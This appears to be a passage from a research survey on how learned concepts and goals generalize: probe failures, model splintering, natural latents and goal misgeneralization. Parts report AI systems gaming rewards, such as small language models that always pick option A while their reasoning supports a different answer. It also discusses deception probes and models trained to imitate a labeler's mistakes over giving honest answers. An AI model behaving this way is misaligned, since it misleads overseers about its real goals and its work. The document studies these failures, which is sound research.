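*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) offers a reason probes can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. A network may represent more concepts than it has dimensions, and then their directions cannot all be at right angles. Take three concepts, A, B and C, whose directions lie 120° apart in a plane. A probe along A's direction reads 1 when only A is present at full strength, and −0.5 when only B or only C is. If A is present at a strength of 0.4 and B at full strength, the probe reads 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which is below its reading of 0 when all three are absent. Turning the probe until B no longer affects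 it makes it more sensitive to C. The problem would never appear in training examples that contain one concept at a time.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on simple yes-or-no questions to find a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers. The probe's scores reversed, so false answers were classified as factual. This suggested that the probe tracked which answer was appropriate, so they trained a new one with opposite-day examples included, and it stayed accurate on them.

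The new probe still failed in longer conversations. In one, which Lampinen and colleagues replayed to the model from a script, an AI system describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The probe's readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but those for questions about chakras reversed. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Correct answers with no conversation | Correct answers after the chakra conversation |
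|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

A check on general facts would therefore have shown that the probe still worked, while it was reading false claims about chakras as factual.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role and that its knowledge had not changed. In a scripted argument about machine consciousness, the readings switched back and forth as the model took each side. Science-fiction stories, which the prompt clearly presented as fiction, had much less effect. The reversal was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, so the problem may grow with model size. The study covers only a few conversations.

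### The value axis

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a direction that encodes how likely a model's current approach is to succeed, which is "value" in the reinforcement learning sense. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They took the first paragraph written after the player discovers the rule and compared the activity of another model, Qwen3-8B, before and after the point where the paragraph satisfies the rule. The value axis is the average of these differences.

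The axis separated the "before" tokens from the "after" tokens on 25 rules not used to build it, with an AUROC of at least 0.95 in layers 21 and 22. But this test departs very little from the training data, because the game, the feedback and the layout of the conversation are the same and the rules are new. The "after" tokens also always come later in the paragraph, so a direction that encoded position could score well.

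Other tests used inputs less like the game. On competition math problems, the axis separated those where the model usually said its answer was correct from those where it usually didn't, with an AUROC just above 0.75. The reading was higher for "yes" than for "no" when the question was whether the answer was correct, and lower when the question was whether it was incorrect, which position in a paragraph can't explain. The axis also gave higher readings to working code than to the same code with its lines shuffled, but it separated working code less clearly from code with subtle bugs.

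The axis therefore seems to reflect confidence in several kinds of task, but the 0.95 does not measure how well it would work outside the game. Its reading can also rise for reasons unrelated to success. Jiang and colleagues trained models to prefer an arbitrary word, which raised the reading for that word. These models wrote fewer explanatory comments when they had to use the word in names in their code. They also wrote fewer when the experimenters raised the value signal directly. Most of this evidence comes from Qwen3-8B, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the way they built the axis may have introduced accidental features.

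### A changed concept or a poor probe

When a probe fails on new inputs, the model may represent the concept differently on those inputs, or the probe may always have tracked something correlated with the concept. Training another probe on the new inputs shows whether the information is still present. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers use steering: they add a multiple of the probe's direction to the model's activations and check whether its answers change.

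| Effect of steering on the original inputs | Effect on the new inputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | As expected | The model uses the direction in both cases, and the probe's failure has another cause |
| As expected | None, or the reverse | The direction's role in the model has changed |
| None | None | The probe reads a correlate, or a signal that the model computes but does not use |

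The chakra conversation looks like the second case. Steering Gemma towards "yes, this is factual" pushed its answers towards "yes" when there was no conversation, but pushed answers about chakras towards "no" after the conversation. In the conversation about consciousness, steering still pushed answers towards "yes". Lampinen and colleagues steered with a direction found just before the model answers, but the reversed readings came from the answer itself, so the steering result does not directly test the direction that the probe read.

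Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the correct answer over an incorrect one by about 5% on average, while the general truth direction lowered them by about 7%. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones drive the answers. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also finds that the directions that detect deception can differ from those that control it.

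*Position* (2026) argues that when steering fails, a probe may still be a good detector, although the failure weakens claims about how the model works. The paper also finds that published deception probes often raise false alarms on harmless sarcasm and recited text. If a model does not use the signal that a probe reads, that signal could also change on new inputs without changing the model's answers, so a person relying on the probe might not notice.

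## When a finer model of the world splits a concept

Some failures are harder to call errors than a probe's misreading of "The city of Paris is not in Australia", where everyone agrees on the right answer. They occur because people defined the concept using a simpler picture of the world, and the new situation does not fit that picture. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a police AI that has learned an old definition of death, that the heart has stopped, and would arrest heart-transplant surgeons for killing their patients. The definition worked when a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always occurred together, but medicine has since made it possible for one to occur without the others.

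Franklin and colleagues use the term **model splintering** for cases where the features that a concept bundles together stop occurring together, and the concept no longer clearly applies. **Value splintering** is model splintering that affects a concept on which a goal or reward depends. The remedy for model splintering is **concept extrapolation**, which extends the concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. They call this **value extrapolation** when the concept is a value or goal.

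### Models, refinements and rewards

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, has also proposed a formal account. A model in his sense has three parts:

- **Features** are the properties that the model uses, such as pressure and temperature.
- **Environments** are the combinations of feature values for which the model is supposed to hold. For Newtonian mechanics, they would exclude speeds near that of light.
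- **A probability rule** gives the probability of some features when others are known.

The set of environments therefore works as a regime of validity that belongs to the model's definition.

A finer model refines a coarser one if it covers at least the same situations and does at least as well by some standard, such as accuracy. A function q maps an environment in the finer model to the matching environment in the coarser one by dropping the extra detail. Many fine environments can match the same coarse one, and some may have no match because the finer model can cover situations that the coarser one doesn't.

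Now suppose a reward R gives a number to each coarse environment. To use it in the finer model, one needs a new reward R* that satisfies

R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every fine environment e that has a coarse match. Armstrong calls R* a refactoring of R. The equation determines the reward wherever there is a match and leaves it open everywhere else. The reward splinters if reasonable refactorings disagree there. The same definition covers other concepts, since one can treat a concept as a reward of 1 where it applies and 0 where it does not.

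### Two gases in a cylinder

One of Armstrong's examples is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. It relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas, where R is a constant and a mole is a fixed number of molecules. The law treats molecules as points that do not attract each other. The van der Waals equation corrects for both simplifications:

(P + n²a/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here a measures how strongly the molecules attract each other, b measures their size, and both depend on the gas. OpenStax's *Non-Ideal Gas Behavior* lists an a of 3.59 for carbon dioxide and 0.0342 for helium, about a hundred times less, and a b of 0.0427 and 0.0237 (in litres, atmospheres and moles). These constants give the following pressures, in atmospheres, for a 10-litre cylinder at 300 kelvin:

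| Moles of gas | Ideal gas law | Helium | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.985 | 0.986 | 0.981 |
| 4 | 9.85 | 9.94 | 9.44 |
| 20 | 49.2 | 51.5 | 39.5 |

With 0.4 moles, the ideal gas law is accurate to within 0.5% for both gases, so the coarser model can treat the two cylinders as the same environment. With 20 moles, the pressure it predicts is 25% too high for carbon dioxide and 4.5% too low for helium. Each cylinder has a definite pressure, so these are ordinary wrong answers.

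A concept that relied on the ideal gas law can lose its meaning under the same conditions. Suppose a machine earns a reward for how full it makes each cylinder, and it has only worked at about one atmosphere. "Full" could refer to the pressure or to the number of moles inside. At low pressure this makes no difference, because the two are proportional. Now someone asks for a cylinder fifty times as full. If fullness is the amount of gas, the machine should put in 20 moles, whether the gas is helium or carbon dioxide. If fullness is pressure, it should stop at about 49 atmospheres, which takes 19 moles of helium but 27 of carbon dioxide.

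More accurate physics can't determine whether a "full" gas cylinder is one that holds a certain number of moles or one that has reached a certain pressure, because that depends on what the person needs to know. A customer buying gas cares about moles, while an engineer worried that the cylinder might burst cares about pressure.

### Bleggs and rubes

Everyday categories can split in the same way. The essay *Disguised Queries* describes a factory worker who sorts objects into two bins, one for bleggs, which are blue, furred and egg-shaped, and one for rubes, which are red, smooth and cube-shaped. The sorting is useful because bleggs usually contain vanadium and rubes usually contain palladium. But about 2% of ordinary-looking bleggs contain palladium, and these glow in the dark about as often as other bleggs do. Such an object belongs in the rube bin, but someone guessing whether it glows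 should treat it as a blegg. Asking whether an object is a blegg had stood in for asking whether it contains vanadium and whether it glows, two questions that usually have the same answer.

Armstrong uses the factory to show how a reward splinters. Suppose a supervisor thinks only about color and rewards an AI system for each red object it finds. The system also detects shape and texture. If each feature counts as 1 when it is typical of a rube and 0 when it is typical of a blegg, all three of these rules fit the training data:

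| Rule | Ordinary rube | Ordinary blegg | Red furred egg | Blue smooth cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cube | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cube + smooth − red | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The last rule penalizes redness, the one feature the supervisor had in mind, and still gives the right reward for every ordinary object.

Extra detail does not always cause splintering. If the system learns to tell red from reddish-purple, but every reddish-purple object is still a smooth cube, the reward carries over.

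Taken literally, though, the definition would make every reward splinter, because "count red objects, except the next one to arrive" also fits the training data. Armstrong therefore considers only natural refactorings, which can be defined simply in terms of the model's features. A reward splinters if it has no natural refactoring, or if two natural refactorings differ by more than some tolerance. He admits that this definition contains several vague terms. Simplicity also depends on which features the model uses.

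Daniel Filan pressed Armstrong on this in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Filan's example was Bitcoin's blockchain, a public record of transactions that grows longer almost every day. Any value could in principle reverse once the blockchain reaches a new length, and no past data would rule this out. Armstrong agreed that concepts splinter constantly in this sense, but said that the range of acceptable extensions does not keep growing. He would exclude sudden reversals because they make a value more complex, human values rarely behave that way, and people would say they don't want them. This is a sensible reply, but part of it relies on human judgment about which features matter, which the formalism does not supply.

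A series of small changes can also hide a splintering. Suppose the system moves to a warehouse where color and shape vary independently, but at first it models only color. The reward carries over as "count red objects". When the system later starts to model shape too, "count red objects" carries over again. Each step looks harmless, but if the system compared its final model directly with the training data, it would find that "count cubes" fits that data equally well. Armstrong concludes that a system should check each new model against the original training environment and not just against its previous model.

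### De Blanc's map between models

Armstrong's definition can show that a reward has several extensions, but not which one to use. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had earlier looked for an automatic way to choose. An agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces its ontology, meaning its model of its environment, and its goal has no clear definition in the new one. For example, an agent might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that doesn't contain atoms as distinct objects, it can't plan until it works out what its goal now refers to.

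Designers could avoid the crisis by giving the agent a goal about its own sensor readings, which remain part of every model. De Blanc rejects this option because designers care about the world outside the agent, and the agent might learn to manipulate the readings.

Instead, he translates each state of the new model into a state of the old one, or into a probability for each of several old states. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it translates to. To find the translation, a program adjusts two maps, one in each direction, until either model can stand in for the other:

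1. It takes a state in the new model and translates it into the old model.
2. It uses the old model to predict the effect of an action.
3. It translates the result back and compares it with the new model's own prediction.

The program does the same starting from the old model and also compares the sensor readings the two models predict. It searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

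De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five positions. The best result from ten searches was:

| New position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old position | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |

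The right end translates to the right end, so the goal survives. If the goal had instead been to stand at old position 2, new position 2 would have a value of 1 and new position 3 a value of about 0.5. The 0.5 depends only on how well the two models' predictions match, not on whether the designers would have counted the middle of the corridor as a success. The method always produces a value, even where the goal has splintered and someone ought to decide.

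De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states, and the computation becomes impractical when there are many. The search found several local optima, so a single run may end on a poor one. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

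### How medicine divided death

The concept of death has changed in this way within living memory. Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant in December 1967, when no country had a law on brain death. The donor had a fatal head injury. According to *Reperfusion Strategies in Donation After Circulatory Death Heart Transplantation*, the team turned off her ventilator, waited until her heart had shown no electrical activity for five minutes, and had a medical examiner pronounce her dead before they removed the heart.

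The following year, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that an irreversible coma should count as death, even if machines kept the patient's heart and lungs working. American states then passed differing laws. As *Defining Death Anew* recounts, many people were uncomfortable that patients in the same condition could be dead in one place and alive in another. The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law published in 1980, offered a common definition, under which a person is dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain.

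All fifty states have adopted some form of the act, but the definition of death still varies. *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* describes New Jersey's exception, under which people with a religious objection can require doctors to declare death only by heart and lung criteria.

| Case | Circulation | Brain function | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary death | Lost | Lost | Dead by either standard |
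| Patient during a heart transplant | A machine maintains it | Recoverable | Alive |
| Patient on a ventilator after total brain failure | Continues | Lost | Dead under the act, but possibly alive in New Jersey |
| Frozen body that future doctors might revive | Stopped | Stopped | No settled answer |

The last row comes from DeGrazia (2021, *Notes to The Definition of Death*), who thinks a living person whose body had been frozen would seem neither alive nor dead.

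Misdiagnosing death is different from disagreeing about what death is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Definition of Death* separates standards, such as the loss of all brain function, from the clinical tests that show whether a patient meets them. If a test misses some remaining brain activity, a better test would correct the error, but no test can establish whether the right standard is loss of brain function or loss of circulation.

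People could use different standards of death for different purposes, as the factory could with its bleggs. But *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* argues that public policy needs a clear line, because consent to treatment, organ donation, marriage, insurance and inheritance all depend on whether a person is alive.

The word "irreversible" in the act has also begun to split. Surgeons can now restart blood flow in a donor's body after the heart has stopped, so "irreversible" could mean either that nobody can restart the circulation or that nobody is going to. *Barriers and solutions for introducing donation after circulatory death (DCD) in Japan* describes a European statement on transplantation that prefers the word "permanent", meaning that circulation will not return by itself and nobody has tried to restart it. Stein (2026), in *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the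 dead donor rule'*, reports that bioethicists still have serious questions about a procedure that keeps blood flowing through donated organs, despite new guidelines meant to protect donors.

Brain death is in dispute too. *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny* (Ma, 2026) describes parents who sued to stop a hospital from testing whether their two-year-old daughter was brain-dead. A state legislator who drew attention to their case said, "This is not settled science." Science can improve the tests, but choosing the standard for death is partly a decision about what matters in a human life.

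### When people know the answer and when they do not

The police AI that arrests transplant surgeons lacks information that people have, since almost everyone agrees that the patient on the operating table is alive. Franklin and colleagues give a real case of the same kind, a classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but was actually detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat them. Radiologists know the difference, so developers can correct such a system by adding X-rays of untreated patients or by having it refer uncertain cases to a person.

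More feedback doesn't help in the same way with the frozen body, because people have no settled answer to give. Armstrong gives the example of happiness. Today, happy people usually have friends, interesting thoughts, a sense of identity and memories that connect one day to the next. He thinks there is no answer yet to whether a being with pleasant feelings but no continuous experience would be happy, and that people will have to choose one. If a developer collects labels for such cases, they may depend on how the question was asked. Armstrong told AXRP that presenting a story in the right way can make almost any behavior look like what fairness requires.

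Physics may give too hopeful a picture, because its old concepts often have one clear successor. Armstrong's example is energy, which carried over from Newton's physics to Einstein's in a modified form. But temperature has two successors, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of being warm or cold. Moral concepts have sometimes extended well. Armstrong sees a fairly direct line from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, although those who wrote the phrase did not intend it.

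Where people have no answer, a system can act cautiously and try to satisfy several extensions at once. Few people could put a value on the *Mona Lisa* in human lives, but almost any answer would favor a world with both art and people. This approach fails when two extensions are exact opposites. Filan pointed out that averaging a value with its reverse gives zero, so the system would have no preferences. Armstrong agreed that caution does not work in this case and said he had meant it only as a placeholder for a better method. Another option is to avoid creating unclear cases, for example by not freezing anyone until there is a law about it. When such cases arise anyway, people can settle them through legislatures and courts, as they have tried to do with death.

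A system has to identify which kind of case it faces before it can choose a remedy, and its uncertainty may not reveal this. In both kinds, several ways of extending the concept fit the training data but give different answers for the new case. The system also needs evidence about people, such as whether they agree with each other and whether they give the same answer when someone rewords the question.

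Armstrong regards asking people as a stopgap, even where they know the answer. He thinks it is harder to get a good extension onto the list of candidates in the first place. If a system is already choosing between making people happy and making videos of happy people, most of the problem is solved.

### Is it only underspecification?

Much of this could be described as underspecification. The three blegg rules fit the same training data but disagree elsewhere, as do the shortcuts that Yang and colleagues studied. This failure can occur without a finer model. A classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs may call a white cat a dog, even though the classifier's features are still pixels.

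This objection seems right when people know the correct extension. In those cases the new term "splintering" adds little, and Franklin and colleagues themselves describe splintering as a variation of out-of-distribution behavior.

It adds more when nobody knows the correct extension. Nobody has yet intended any particular rule for the frozen body, whereas discussions of underspecification usually assume that one of the rules that fit the data is the intended one. It may also have been impossible to label the missing distinction in advance. Doctors in 1900 could not have given examples of death that covered ventilators, because their understanding of dying did not include a body that breathes by machine after its brain has failed.

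The formalism is less useful than the concept. Armstrong told AXRP that the formalism can describe almost any change of model, but that he doesn't know whether it is useful except as a thinking tool. It also doesn't provide anything like a breakdown scale. Physicists could estimate an upper limit for Fermi's theory without knowing about the W boson, but checking whether a concept splinters in a finer model requires building that model first.

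### Concepts that survive a change of model

Franklin and colleagues claim that every concept except the mathematical ones is a bundle of correlated features and can therefore splinter. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, though, some concepts should survive when one model replaces another. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post critical of the hypothesis, describes it as John Wentworth's proposal that the world contains compact summaries useful for prediction, and that many different kinds of mind should converge on them.

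Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result of this kind. Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains what they observe with a hidden variable, or latent. The theorem has three conditions:

- **Agreement:** Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation:** For anyone who knows the latent, X₁ contains no further information about X₂. This must hold for Alice's latent and for Bob's.
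- **Redundancy:** Alice's latent can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

If all three conditions hold, Bob's latent determines Alice's, so her concept can be translated into his model. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

Temperature is the standard example. In a gas that has settled to an even temperature, you can work out the temperature from either of two separate regions. Once you know it, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region tells you nothing more about their motion in the other. Suppose Bob has a different theory of the gas, and his latent also mediates between the two regions. It must then contain everything the regions have in common, including the temperature in some form.

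Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, which trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's concept would then have a translation only if X₁ alone determined it, and the same argument applies to X₂.

The theorem still gives a bound when its conditions hold only approximately. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The side that wins the first batch usually wins the second. On average, someone who has seen one batch is uncertain about the winner of the other by only 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias is uncertain about the winner by no more than about 0.12 bits.

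The agreement condition limits how much the theorem helps with splintering. With 0.4 moles in the cylinder, the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation give nearly the same predictions, so concepts that meet the other conditions carry over. With 20 moles, the predictions differ and the theorem no longer applies. Wentworth and Lorell present the theorem as a way to make concepts compatible with future theories insofar as the old theory's predictions were correct. It therefore preserves a concept within the old model's regime of validity but does not determine how to extend the concept beyond it.

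Approximate agreement may not be enough either. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post from the same line of research, describes two agents who observe a channel that carries a million bits. One is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated to the input. About 50 bits of evidence would move either agent to the other's view, yet a natural latent contains a million bits for one agent and none for the other. Choosing the latent more carefully reduces the problem, but the proven limit on the remaining difference gets weaker as the number of variables grows. Some commenters replied that such agents ought to have different concepts, since they believe very different things about the channel. If the commenters are right, a short report of one decisive experiment could still change a system's concepts drastically.

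Natural latents do not always exist. If a gas is hot at one end of a container and cold at the other, no single temperature can be read from both ends. Where a natural latent does exist, people must still find which word or which part of a network corresponds to it. Wentworth and Lorell's main examples are gases, dice and coins. It remains open whether a concept like "honest" meets the conditions.

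A concept can also stop meeting these conditions. Before ventilators, a doctor who checked either the heartbeat or the brain could usually tell whether the other had failed for good, so "alive" came close to satisfying redundancy. Two doctors with quite different theories of life could have translated the word for each other, but those translations would not have settled whether to call a patient on a ventilator "alive" if the heart was still beating after the brain had died.

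## Agents that stay capable but pursue the wrong goal

A system sometimes pursues the wrong goal in new situations even though its designers rewarded it correctly in every training situation. When it pursues that goal competently, researchers call this **goal misgeneralization**. They mostly study it in reinforcement learning, where a system called an agent takes actions in an environment and learns from a reward, a number that scores the results. The agent's skills have a wider regime of validity than the goal it learned.

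An agent that stays capable but pursues the wrong goal can do worse than one with no skills at all. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that had to visit places in a particular order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the places in the worst possible order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe its own rewards, and did far worse than it would have by acting at random.

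### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. The best-known uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they placed it at random, the agent still got past the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

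The success rate alone can hide this failure, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. In a *CoinRun* replication by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the new levels, while a script that always moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%.

Langosco and colleagues also checked what the agent was pursuing by making the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it had learned a different proxy for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

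To distinguish pursuing the wrong goal from plain failure, researchers compared two explanations of an agent's route, that it was heading for some goal or that it was following a fixed program. In a small grid world, a route that led efficiently to the wrong square had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 7% for an agent that had memorized its moves and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

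The training levels in CoinRun varied widely in layout, which helped the agent learn general skills, but the coin was always at the end of the level. When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent missed it much less often.

### When training fits two goals

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem formally. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if, in every training distribution, the same policies (rules for choosing actions) are optimal for both. The second goal diverges substantially from the first if, in some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for the second does very badly on the first.

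For example, suppose an agent starts in the middle of a five-square corridor, and its developers reward it for reaching a coin that is always on square 5 in training.

| | Coin on square 5 (training) | Coin on square 1 (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Best direction for "reach the coin" | Right | Left |
| Best direction for "reach square 5" | Right | Right |
| Reward for an agent that heads for square 5 | 1 | 0 |

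The lemma concerns training methods that may produce any agent with optimal behavior in training. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially divergent one, such a method may produce an agent that misgeneralizes. The argument is short:

1. Imagine an agent that heads for square 5 in every situation.
2. In training, it does exactly what a coin-seeking agent would do, so its behavior is optimal.
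3. The method may produce any agent with optimal behavior, so it may produce this one.
4. When the coin is on square 1, this agent walks away from it.

This is a case of underspecification where the competing rules are goals. Training longer on the same levels doesn't help, because both agents already earn the maximum reward. But the lemma doesn't give a probability for the bad outcome, and it doesn't apply to a training method that reliably favors coins over positions for some other reason.

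Friedl and colleagues are mainly concerned with honesty. Suppose developers train a model to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. If the engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples, "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" are both optimal. The two goals call for different labels only when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. If the engineer does make mistakes in training, and the model can learn to predict them, every fully capable model will imitate the engineer, because that earns more reward than being right.

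Real training environments are seldom perfectly ambiguous about the intended goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for cases where a few training levels distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. If an agent's total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1 and 1% of levels distinguish the goals, pursuing the wrong goal lowers average reward by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average reward could therefore still produce an agent with the wrong goal.

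### Shapes, colors and earlier goals

When two goals earn the same reward in training, something else about the training must determine which one the agent learns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this with mazes of eight by eight squares, each containing a goal object such as a red cross. The agent saw the maze as an image, gained 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that did not reach it. When the object was always a red cross, the reward did not determine whether the agent should value redness, crosses or both.

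Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 possible goals formed by combining three colors with four shapes. They then retrained copies of each agent on every red or black object. Their main analysis covers 108 agents, the 12 originals and 96 retrained copies. They tested each agent in 276 new environments, one for each pair of 24 objects, some of which had a new color or shape. They ran each agent 100 times in each environment and recorded which object it reached first in each run.

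Nothing in the training required an agent's choices between these objects to be consistent. To see whether they were, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

probability of choosing A over B = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ is the same function as in the truth probes. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the others. This figure covers an extended set of 298 agents, some of which trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, and it leaves out near-ties. Most agents therefore had a fairly stable ranking of objects, even outside their training distribution.

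Shape usually influenced the ranking more than color. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, which was also the color of the walls, had the weakest. But the result depended on which features were paired. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. In an earlier maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent favored color over shape, choosing the yellow gem 89% of the time.

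Early goals also persisted through later training. An agent that learned to pursue a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on the red cross. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and added little preference for the new one. For example, an agent that already pursued one red object and then trained on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent that started with the red cross. The order of two such goals could therefore change the final preferences considerably.

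### Predicting goals from the training history

Brown and Young also devised a method, latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's preferences from the sequence of goals it trained on. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them:

1. All ten numbers start at the same value.
2. The method calculates a value v for the current goal object by adding the contributions of its color and shape. The simulated agent reaches the object with probability eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ).
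3. It adjusts the ten numbers to raise this probability, with a penalty for certainty that makes v level off near 1/τ, where τ is a constant.
4. If there is a second goal, the simulation continues from the numbers that the first one left.

A table of similarities between features determines how much training on one object raises the value of another. If all values start at zero and each stage runs to the end, the result is

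value of an object = (1/τ) × (its similarity to the goal) / (the goal's similarity to itself)

With the similarities that Brown and Young fitted, this formula gives the following values, as a share of the training goal's own value:

| Training goal | Same shape in blue | Red ring |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 63% | 25% |
| Red diamond | 42% | 47% |

So the formula reproduces the switch from shape to color. It also explains why an old feature can block a new one. After training on a red diamond, a red cross already has 42% of its final value. The second stage only has to add the remaining 58%, and part of that goes to redness, so crosses gain less than they would if training had started from scratch.

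The similarities, τ and the starting value are 57 fitted constants in total, and all 298 agents share the same values. Brown and Young measured the method's error by how far its predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, where zero is a perfect match.

| Fitted to | Tested on | Error when guessing | Error of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | The same agents | 0.368 | 0.151 |
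| Three quarters of training histories | The remaining quarter | 0.368 | 0.153 |
| Agents with one goal | Agents with two goals in sequence | 0.378 | 0.185 |
| Agents trained without a worthless object | Agents trained with one | 0.366 | 0.154 |

Even scores fitted separately to every agent and object have an error of 0.092, so the method closes nearly four fifths of the gap between the error from guessing and that minimum. When fitted to all the agents, the method predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases, or 79.03% on a measure that ignores runs in which the agent reached neither object.

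The third row most resembles how physicists use an effective theory, because constants measured in simple cases predict the outcome in more complicated ones. On new training histories, a version that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well as the full method, with an error of 0.155, while a version that used only the last goal had an error of 0.207. Earlier goals therefore matter, but either their order matters less or the method does not capture its effect well.

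These results come from one kind of network, one learning algorithm and at most two stages of training, with a single run for each training history. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which suits objects built from a short list of colors and shapes but may not suit more complex goals. The similarities came from tens of thousands of measurements of what agents did outside their training distribution, so the method can predict a new agent's preferences only after researchers have observed many similar agents under those conditions.

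### Language models that pass training and fail elsewhere

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes a counterpart of CoinRun for small language models. The models trained on multiple-choice math problems whose right answer was always option A, so solving the problem and choosing A earned the same reward. When the options were shuffled after training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, close to chance. The same model got about 67% right if the options had also been shuffled in training.

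Some models could still do the math. An AI judge found that in 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's test answers, the reasoning supported the right option but the model selected a wrong one, compared with 6% after ordinary training. The share was 19% under a stricter check that looked for the correct final number in the reasoning. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not adopt the shortcut. The shortcut is a weaker case of goal misgeneralization than CoinRun, because choosing A takes no skill, whereas the CoinRun agent had to get past obstacles to reach the wrong place.

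In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) made models fail in a way they had chosen beforehand. They first trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to imitate two characters responding to ordinary science questions, each with a label, A or B, in front of it. Alice answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and Bob does the reverse. After this stage, the model replied as each character about half the time.

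Reinforcement learning on questions labeled A, with rewards only for correct answers, then raised accuracy on those questions from 40% to 63% but lowered it on questions labeled B from 40% to zero. The model had learned to reply as Alice. It still had the knowledge it needed for the B questions, since they were the same as the A questions apart from the label. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect.

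A simple model of the process explains this. Suppose the system chooses Alice and Bob with probabilities w₁ and w₂, and training can change only these probabilities. Reinforcement learning then raises the tendency to choose a character at a rate of

w × (the character's average reward − the overall average reward)

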